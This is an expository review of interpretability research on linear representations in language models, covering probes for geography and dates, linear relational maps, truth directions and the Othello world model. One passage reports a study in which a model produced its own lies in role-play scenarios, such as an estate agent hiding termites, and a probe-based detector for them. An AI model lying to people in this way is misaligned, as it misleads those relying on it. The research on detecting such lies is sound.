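Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on new names with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. The table gives the scores at 60% of the models' depth.

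| Dataset | Names | Linear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Non-linear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

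The scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher, and Llama 2 did much better than Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the amount of training text explains the gap between the families, since Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

The non-linear probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden units. Across all three Llama models and all six datasets, its R² was never more than 0.02 above the linear probe's, and it was sometimes lower. This is good evidence that place and time are linearly readable.

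Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name hardly changed the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them. Headlines were easier to date from the hidden state at a period added to the end than from the one at their last word, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence at its closing punctuation.

### Coordinates or country labels

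A high R² does not show that the model itself has anything like coordinates. Suppose that it only has a direction a(c) for each country c, that these directions are at right angles and of length one, and that each place activates the direction of its own country. The probe could then be

w = Σ latitude(c)·a(c),

which gives every place the average latitude of its country. Most of the world's variation in latitude lies between countries, so the score would be high. But the map would be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates in the training data.

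To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe with one country left out at a time, then used it to predict the locations of places in that country. A probe that relied on country labels would have no weight for the missing country. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They measured proximity error, which for each name is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions give an error of 0.5.

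In the 70B model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far better than chance. For boroughs, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, so the probe recovered little of the map of New York. It usually placed the missing countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees. They concede that a hierarchy of labels that cross national borders, perhaps including "tropical" or "Mediterranean", could produce the same result.

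The evidence is better for time. Leaving a whole century out of the probe's training data raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119, so the probe could place people in a century it had no examples from. Labels that span several centuries could still explain this.

To check whether the model also uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons in the feed-forward blocks whose weights resemble a probe direction. The activation of one such neuron, in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed the activation at different values in prompts that ended in "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. Switching off a neuron for location made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a sentence about Mount Etna. These tests show that the model uses the neurons, but they do not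 test the full probe direction.

### What co-occurrence alone would yield

Gurnee and Tegmark present their result as evidence against the view that language models learn only superficial statistics. But simple word counts also contain geographic information, because texts tend to mention nearby places together. A small example shows how coordinates can be computed from such counts.

Three towns A, B and C lie in that order along a road. Say that the strength of co-occurrence is 3 for a town with itself, 2 for neighbours and 1 for A with C. A word-embedding method that looks for vectors with these numbers as dot products could find

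A = (1, √2, 0), B = (0, √2, 1), C = (−1, √2, 0).

The first coordinate is the position along the road, although the method had no information about positions. Any other exact solution in three dimensions is a rotation or reflection of this one, so a linear probe could still read the position from it.

The example works because the strength of co-occurrence between two towns depends only on the distance between them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) call this property translation symmetry in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They show that real text has it; for instance, how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry of months, years and places in word-embedding models, and report that their predictions match large language models.

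They also removed every sentence that names two months, and the geometry remained. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that controls the statistics of many words at once. "January" and "February" both occur with "snow", so their vectors can end up close together even if the two words never appear in the same sentence.

Earlier attempts to recover maps from word counts or word vectors covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, according to Gurnee and Tegmark. But they did not fit their own probe to co-occurrence vectors for the same 39,585 places, so it is unclear how much of its R² of 0.911 could be reached from co-occurrence statistics alone. The theory of Karkada and colleagues also makes the contrast between statistics and a world model less sharp, because the statistics may themselves contain a coherent map.

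### Relations as linear maps

A latitude probe reads one number from a name. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a linear map can produce an answer such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" after some middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". All the remaining layers lie between s and o, and so do the words "plays the". Write F for this whole computation, so that o = F(s). The hypothesis is that for a given relation

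F(s) ≈ Ws + b

with the same W and b for every subject. The constant offset of word analogies is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged. The theory of word pairs in the output table covers only the last vector, so it does not predict that such a map exists.

Hernandez and colleagues take W from the model's own derivatives. The Jacobian J of F is a matrix that records how each coordinate of the output responds to a small change in each coordinate of the input. If raising coordinate 5 of s by 0.01 raises coordinate 9 of o by 0.03, the entry in row 9 and column 5 is 3. Near a known subject s₀, calculus gives

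F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀).

They compute J for eight example subjects and average:

W = mean of Jᵢ, b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ).

The prompt for each example starts with the other seven facts, so that the model gives the right kind of answer.

The resulting map underestimates how much the output changes, partly because normalization in the later layers hides changes in the length of a vector. For the capital relation, the real change in the output between two countries was about four times the estimate. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply W by a constant β. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a β of 2.25 raised the average share of matching predictions from 0.43 to 0.59.

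This share is called faithfulness. It measures how often the map and the full model predict the same first token for new subjects. A second score, causality, tests the map in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, the researcher adds

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

to s, where o′ is the final hidden state for a guitarist and W† is an approximate inverse of W. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. An exact inverse would not work well, because W shrinks some directions almost to nothing and inverting it would magnify the noise in them. W† keeps only the directions that W transmits strongly.

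Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model gets right. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of them. The table shows eight relations, each at the layer where the edits worked best.

| Relation | Possible answers | Layer | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
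| Country to capital | 24 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Person to father | 968 | 8 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Simpler maps, such as adding a constant vector to s, did worse, so the matrix matters. Applying the method to the subject's input embedding also gave low faithfulness, which suggests that the early layers have to add the facts first.

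For the relation from athlete to sport, the map worked well on hidden states extracted from layers 7 to 17, then failed abruptly at later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers discard facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. The drop disappeared when they removed the words "plays the sport of" from the prompts, so that the sport came right after the name, which supports this explanation.

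The maps can also read a fact that the model does not state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts in which they repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked for the capital again. On 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time, while the linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, did so 54% of the time.

### Why capitals work and chief executives do not

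GPT-J can name the chief executives of dozens of companies, yet the linear map almost never reproduces its answers. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the map does worst on relations whose answers are people or companies. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so it may use a more complicated process over several layers. Their scoring method does not explain the failure. It checks only the first token of each answer, and the 968 fathers' names start with just 400 different tokens in GPT-J, which should make a match easier.

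Rohweder and colleagues hypothesize that a relation is linear if the model associates its answer with the subject's name even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. To test this, they computed average Jacobians for the prompt "… is known for", which mentions no relation. They multiplied each subject's hidden state by these Jacobians, decoded the result into tokens and recorded how high the model's answer to the real question ranked. In OLMo 3 7B, this ranking predicted the faithfulness of 28 relations with a rank correlation of 0.77. A variant that subtracts what similar entities have in common reached 0.74.

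In six other models, the correlation was between 0.42 and 0.69. In two of them, decoding the hidden state directly predicted faithfulness better than the Jacobian method did, so the link between salience and linearity does not depend on using a Jacobian.

Salience only partly explains how faithful a map is. The map for chief executives was 26 percentage points less faithful than its salience predicted, and the one for fathers was 38 points less faithful. In both relations, almost every subject has a different answer. The map from first names to gender was 29 points more faithful than predicted, since there are only two possible answers. The map from people to universities was also more faithful than predicted, but for 54 of the 91 people the model's answer was just "University", the first token of many university names.

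Rohweder and colleagues also tested the map's two parts, Ws and b, separately. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and fitted one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital map gave the correct answer for 12 countries. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced its Ws with the one from the largest-city map and kept b, but none when they used b alone. The matrix W therefore seems to bring out what is specific to the country, while b seems to select the kind of answer.

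The map may also fail because of how it is estimated. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, fitted probes to thousands of examples instead of averaging a few Jacobians. They used whole sentences rather than names and asked about each sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth. For each permitted answer y, they computed a score w(y)·h + b(y), where h is the hidden state of the sentence alone, and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax. They trained the probe to match the probabilities the model assigns when given both the sentence and the question, so the probe learns the model's answers, including its mistakes.

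The probe agreed with the model's answers about language with an F1 score of 0.98 at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect. For tense and truth, the score was about 0.9 or higher in both models. For subjectivity, it was 0.88 in Llama and 0.50 in Gemma, which gave nearly the same answer to every sentence. The Jacobian method of Hernandez and colleagues came close to these results only for truth.

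A failed Jacobian map is therefore weak evidence that a relation is non-linear. Hernandez and colleagues also tried ordinary linear regression on the company relation, but eight examples are far too few for thousands of coordinates. The probe of Valer and colleagues would not establish whether the relation is linear either, because it needs examples of every permitted answer, and most chief executives run only one company.

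### Counting co-occurrences in the training data

Capitals also differ from chief executives in how often they appear in text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares the quality of relational maps with counts from the training data. It uses 24 factual relations from the same collection, excluding the one from landmarks to continents because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. The models were GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose developers have published the training text and intermediate checkpoints. For OLMo, Merullo and colleagues counted how often each subject and object appeared together in a training sequence, at eight points between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens.

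The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Causality usually exceeded 0.9 once the average passed about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. The threshold applied at early checkpoints too, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than how far training has progressed.

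Linearity and accuracy mostly rise together, but one can be much higher than the other. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, but only 44% of the edits succeeded. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The relation from foods to their countries of origin showed the opposite pattern at one checkpoint, where 65% of the edits succeeded but accuracy was 42%. A model can therefore know a fact without having a good linear map for its relation, and the map can form before the model's answers are reliable.

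Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate how often an object appears in a language model's training data from the quality of the maps. For relations the regression had not trained on, its estimate was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. It did little better than guessing the average when estimating how often a subject and object appear together.

These results don't show that frequent co-occurrence causes linear maps. Countries are more famous than companies, questions about them have fewer possible answers, and their capitals are among the first things people write about them. Each of these differences could raise both the co-occurrence count and the quality of the map. Comparing checkpoints on the same relation removes some of these differences, but everything else in the model also improves as the count grows. A direct test would be to train two models on texts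 that differ only in how often the pairs appear together.

Later evidence makes a simple frequency threshold less convincing. In OLMo 3 7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness, compared with 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Merullo and colleagues, who measured causality and used a different type of correlation. Karkada and colleagues' experiment with the deleted sentences is closer to a causal test. It suggests that months, at least, do not need to appear together to have their usual positions in the geometry, because other words carry the same information.

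### Parents and children in a hierarchy of concepts

Relations can also form chains. Osaka is part of Japan, Japan is part of Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia is part of Asia. The work on polytopes and right angles in the output table also covered hierarchies, but only for single-token words. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues studied hierarchies in hidden states instead, so that they could include multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth" (*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, 2026).

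They built hierarchies of locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics, and used the Jacobian method to fit a separate relational map at every level of each hierarchy. Each map takes the middle-layer hidden state of the last token of the child's name to the average hidden state over the tokens of the parent's name. An approximate inverse of the map takes the parent back into the space of the children, which gives each parent a concept vector v. To classify a new child with hidden state a, they choose the parent with the largest v·a.

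They fitted the maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others. For locations, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test. To measure causality, they subtracted the vector of the true parent, added that of another, and checked whether the new parent became more probable than the true one. This test is easier to pass than that of Hernandez and colleagues, in which the new answer has to become the top prediction. The table gives accuracy first and causality second.

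| Model | Locations | People | Organizations | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.12 |

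A name's parent category can be read in all four models. This is better evidence of learned structure than right angles are, because invented categories also produce right angles but would give no basis for assigning a new name to the correct parent. It is much less certain that the directions also steer the model. In Qwen3 14B, the method found the right parent for 80% of organisms, but only 12% of the edits worked.

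Some errors affect only one level of the chain, because each level has its own map and the answers can be inconsistent. Applied to Llama 3.1 8B's vectors, the maps placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but correctly in Eastern Asia, and classed the dolphin correctly as a cetacean but then as a fish.

Sakata and colleagues also varied the number of directions that the inverse map could use. The best results came from about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have 3,000 to 5,000. This fits the earlier results for GPT-J, where Hernandez and colleagues' best edits used 17 to 243 directions, depending on the relation. The subspaces for people, places and organisms were largely different, but parents and children were arranged similarly inside them. The size of the subspace may depend partly on the data, because the concept vectors at one level cannot span more dimensions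 than there are parents. These hierarchies have 219 to 461 concepts at their third level.

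## True and false statements read at their closing token

Whether a sentence is true depends on how its words combine. "Chicago" and "Canada" both appear in many true statements, but "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones using their hidden states. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that it failed on statements containing the word "not", so it had probably learned a feature that only correlated with truth in its training data.

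In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that would pass such tests. They used the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and built short, uncontroversial statements from fixed templates about the countries of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other sets negated the statements about cities and words, or joined two statements about cities with "and" or "or". They used three rougher collections from earlier work only for testing.

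### Locating the signal

To find out which hidden states matter, Marks and Tegmark swapped them between two runs, a method called activation patching. One prompt gave two labelled examples and then ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The other had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which made the statement true. They saved every hidden state from the Toronto run. Then they ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the hidden state at one token and one layer with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and recorded

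log P("TRUE") − log P("FALSE")

for the next token. If this number rises sharply, the later layers depend on whatever differs between the two runs at that token and layer.

Replacing hidden states had a large effect at three places in the 13B model. Two were unsurprising: the city's name, where the prompts differ, and the end of the prompt, where the hidden state already decodes to words like "true". The third was at "Canada" and the full stop after it. These two tokens are the same in both prompts, so their hidden states can differ only because of what attention brought in from earlier tokens. For the rest of their analysis, Marks and Tegmark used the latest hidden state in this group, which in the 13B model is the residual stream at the full stop in layer 15. The 7B model had the same pattern. The 70B model had it for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words, so the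 full stop is not always the right extraction point.

### Why a full stop can hold a summary

A model can represent a statement's truth at the closing full stop, which is useful to researchers because the token has almost no meaning of its own. Its input vector is the same in every statement, so differences between its hidden states reflect the context. By contrast, much of the variation in the last word's hidden states comes from the word itself. When Marks and Tegmark read those states instead, the main axes of variation sometimes just grouped the statements ending in "China", whether true or false.

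The full stop is also the first position where the statement has certainly ended. After "Canada", the text could still continue with "'s largest trading partner". Once the full stop's hidden state holds a summary of the statement, the model can read it from that one position at later tokens instead of combining the subject, verb and object again. Training can encourage the model to store a summary there because a hidden state receives a learning signal from the next-token prediction and from every later prediction that uses it through attention.

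Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, measured how much models rely on such summaries. They estimated a sentiment direction from short, templated film reviews, then tested Pythia 2.8B on real one-sentence reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62% (chance is 50%). Removing it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%, so the commas accounted for almost half of the drop. Removing random directions from all tokens changed accuracy by less than 1%.

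In another test, one character in a story loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous" about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues replaced the information that attention heads draw from selected tokens, using a story with the opposite preference. This reduced the difference between the scores of the two answers by 38% when done at the words before the commas and by 37% when done at the commas alone. They then added irrelevant text after each preference and compared the effect of the full stop with that of the phrase before it.

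| Irrelevant tokens added | Effect of the full stop relative to the phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The model's growing reliance on the full stop fits the idea that, when processing later tokens, it uses summaries instead of going back to the original words. In the comma test, however, Tigges and colleagues fixed the attention weights, so the model could not shift attention away from the altered commas. The results show how much the model normally relies on the commas, but it might be able to work without them. Summaries can also form at ordinary words, such as "movie" near the end of the prompt in GPT-2 small.

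### Transfer between topics

Marks and Tegmark compared three ways of fitting a truth direction. Logistic regression fits a linear probe to the labels. Contrast-consistent search, introduced by Burns and colleagues, uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its opposite contradictory scores. The third method takes the difference θ between the mean hidden states of true and false statements. For this method, they centred the data and scored a statement with hidden state x by θ·x. For new statements from the dataset used for fitting, they used θᵀΣ⁻¹x instead, where Σ is the covariance within the two classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the direction away from other features that vary in the data.

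The strongest transfer came when Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then used them to classify statements about Spanish words as true or false. In the 13B and 70B models, all three methods exceeded 95% accuracy. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so directions that tracked particular words could not have produced this accuracy.

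Probes transferred better when their training data contained both statements and their opposites. A model might have a direction that represents "these two things belong together". This direction would correlate with truth in statements like "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in statements like "Paris is not in France". A probe trained only on affirmative statements could therefore learn this direction instead of one for truth. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data makes the direction useless for separating true statements from false ones. Most of the resulting improvement was on negated statements about Spanish words.

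The separation also depended on model size. In the 7B model, the number statements clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but the direction for "larger than" was opposite to the one for "smaller than". A feature for "the first number is larger" would produce this pattern. Both kinds of statement separated along a common direction only in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark take this as evidence that larger models represent more abstract properties.

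True sentences are often more probable than false ones, so the direction might only measure how probable a text is. The negated statements help rule this out, because "The city of Paris is not in France" ends with a very predictable word but is false. The table gives the correlation between truth and the log-probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to each statement.

| Statements | Correlation |
|---|---|
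| Cities | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 |
| Negated Spanish words | −0.89 |

Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to 10,000 texts that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probability probes did well on Spanish words but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The models therefore encode something about truth that probability does not explain.

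To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words and prompted the model to label the statements true or false. They scored the effect from 0, for no effect, to 1, for a shift as large as the normal difference between false and true statements. In the 13B model, adding the mean-difference direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it was about as accurate when used as a probe.

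It is unclear why the mean difference from the probability texts scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. The reason may be that truth and probability are almost indistinguishable for these Spanish statements, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. They also concede that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" using uncontroversial statements.

### Negation and a second direction

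Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the trouble with negation by adding a second direction. They read the residual stream at the final token of each statement in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their statements covered six topics, with and without "not". They approximate each hidden state as

h ≈ μ + τg + τps.

Here μ is the average for the dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and s is a direction whose sign flips for negated statements. Both vectors are estimated by least squares.

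| Statement | Hidden state minus the average |
|---|---|
| True, affirmative | g + s |
| False, affirmative | −g − s |
| True, negated | g − s |
| False, negated | −g + s |

The mean difference of the affirmative statements points along g + s. When we use it on negated statements, the gap between true and false ones is

2(g + s)·(g − s) = 2(‖g‖² − ‖s‖²).

If g and s are equally long, the gap between true and false negated statements is zero, and the probe can't tell them apart. If s is longer, the probe labels every true negated statement false and every false one true. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, s cancels and the mean difference between true and false statements points along g.

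The formula also fits a pattern that Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of Llama 2 13B. In early layers, cities and negated cities separated in opposite directions. In somewhat later layers the two directions were at right angles, and eventually they aligned. One would expect this if s starts out longer than g and ends up shorter.

On topics left out of the fitting, g separated true statements from false ones, with or without the word "not". Adding German translations or statements with "and" and "or" revealed no important third direction. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models. But when they removed both directions from the hidden states, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. That probe did not work on other topics, so each topic seems to have its own features that correlate with truth. Bürger and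 colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

They also tried their method on lies that the model produced itself, in scenarios such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. A classifier based on g and a direction for negation correctly labelled about 94% of 49 lies and 55 truthful replies. The plain mean difference reached 90.5%, and logistic regression 79%. The test is small, but it differs much more from the training data than another set of template sentences would.

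### True statements and correct answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and used a language model to judge the answers. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression probe to the last-layer hidden state at the token that ends the answer.

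The probes transferred well between similar datasets, such as two collections of general-knowledge questions, but usually failed elsewhere. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Training on six datasets together did not produce a good probe for the seventh, and the best weighted sum of the other six probes did not work well either. Results for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were similar.

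"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these angles. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to 60°, while two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The angle between two fitted probes is also an unreliable guide to the angle between the underlying features, because fitting tilts each probe away from whatever else varies in its dataset. The failed transfers are better evidence than the angles. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found smaller cosines between directions from science questions, biology questions and a test of common misconceptions. In five models, most were below 0.17 in size and none exceeded 0.31.

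Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude the correctness of answers from what they mean by truth, so these results contradict the earlier ones less directly than the titles suggest. Their models had almost certainly learned enough to classify "Chicago is in Canada" as false. When a model gives a wrong answer of its own, it may lack the relevant fact or have made a calculation error, and its hidden state need not contain anything that marks the answer as false. A probe then has to rely on signs of difficulty or uncertainty, which could easily differ between arithmetic and biology.

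Azizian and colleagues also trained a single probe on all seven datasets, and it did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. One direction can therefore work for many tasks if the training data include them all, but this is little help in detecting errors on a new kind of question.

### How a truth direction could arise in training

Next-token training includes no labels for whether a statement is true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn the distinction because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of annotated news articles, the chance that two events from the same article were both certainly false was 0.09%, about twice the chance expected if falsehoods were spread at random. A model can therefore use one false claim as evidence that others are more likely in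 the same text.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. The first pair therefore indicates whether the model should trust its memory when it predicts the last token. If there are very many possible attributes, this knowledge reduces the average prediction loss by

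−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is greatest when half the sequences are true.

They then worked out how a one-layer transformer computes the distinction. Let e(x) be the input vector of subject x and u(y) the output vector of attribute y. Leaving out positive factors, attention adds two contributions at the attribute token:

from the subject x: u(correct attribute of x) − e(x)

from the attribute y: e(subject that y belongs to) − u(y)

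If y is the correct attribute of x, all four terms cancel. If not, four vectors at right angles to each other remain, and their sum has length 2 if each has length 1. Their directions vary between false statements, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones at this stage. The normalization step then scales every vector to the same length. A component that all sequences share, such as the vector for the token's position, shrinks more in false sequences because the remaining vectors made them longer before scaling. A linear probe can detect that difference, so in this model the linear structure comes from normalization, a non-linear operation.

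When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters, the model memorized the facts within 1,000 batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on facts in ordinary English learned in the same order. Llama 3 8B behaved as Ravfogel and colleagues' hypothesis predicts, though they don't claim that large models use the same mechanism. Putting two false sentences before a factual prompt made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable than true ones did. Adding the mean difference between true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise the correct answer's probability again.

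In the artificial data, a "true" attribute is the one that usually follows its subject, and tracking truth is useful only for predicting what the same text will claim next. A direction learned for this purpose could match the context rather than the facts when the two disagree.

### Factuality over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the 27B instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3, an open model family from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions and ran the model on each one twice, once with each answer filled in. They saved the residual stream after every layer at the "Yes" or "No" token, which is the word that completes the claim, rather than at a full stop.

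They fitted a logistic regression probe to 90% of a set of generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and kept the rest for testing. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate the wrong answers as more factual.

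In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two questions with reversed answers followed. The probe's margin on held-out questions became negative, as did that of a probe for ethical questions. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. The direction then had to identify the factual answer in both cases. They used this stricter probe for the conversations below.

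Gemma was given two prewritten conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin stayed positive for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The percentage of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly changed in a similar way.

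| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The choice of layer does not explain the reversal. It appeared at the first layer where factuality could be read reliably, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers. It also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

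Lampinen and colleagues think the hidden states follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth depending on whether the current speaker claimed to be conscious. Adding an exchange in which the model criticized its statements about chakras partly reversed the change. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, even when they were about a conscious model with the same name. These quick reversals make a lasting change in the model's knowledge unlikely.

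The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4B version. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so the longer test had no reliable baseline. The study covers few conversations. The chakra conversation is better evidence because the "factual" answer to a question about machine consciousness is open to dispute.

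The probe reads the answer token after the answer is chosen, so these results do not show that the direction influences the model's answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tested steering at the token before the answer. A direction that pushed the model towards "Yes" in an empty context pushed it towards "No" on chakra questions after the chakra conversation. This reversal did not occur in the consciousness conversation.

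A probe fitted on isolated sentences can thus fail in a conversation even when it passes the usual checks. Someone who tested it on general facts halfway through the chakra conversation would conclude that it still worked. A useful check needs labelled statements about the conversation's topic, tested at the point where the probe will be used.

The lie detector of Bürger and colleagues worked in role play, but in their example the prompt mentions the termites, so the agent's denial contradicts the context. In the chakra conversation, the context supports the false claims. Both results would make sense if the direction measures agreement with what the text has established so far, or with facts from training where the text has established nothing.

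## Board squares, weekdays and numbers

In a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, the direction that marks black pieces reverses after every move, much as the factuality probe reversed after a few exchanges in the chakra conversation. For a while, this made the Othello model look like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

### Black and white in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model with eight layers and 512-coordinate hidden states on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names only the square of one move, so the training data don't include the discs' colours or the state of the board.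 The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

To test whether the model tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer, only slightly better than the 26.7% to 28.9% for an untrained network. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer was wrong on as few as 1.7%. When they altered the hidden states until this probe's output matched a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. They concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

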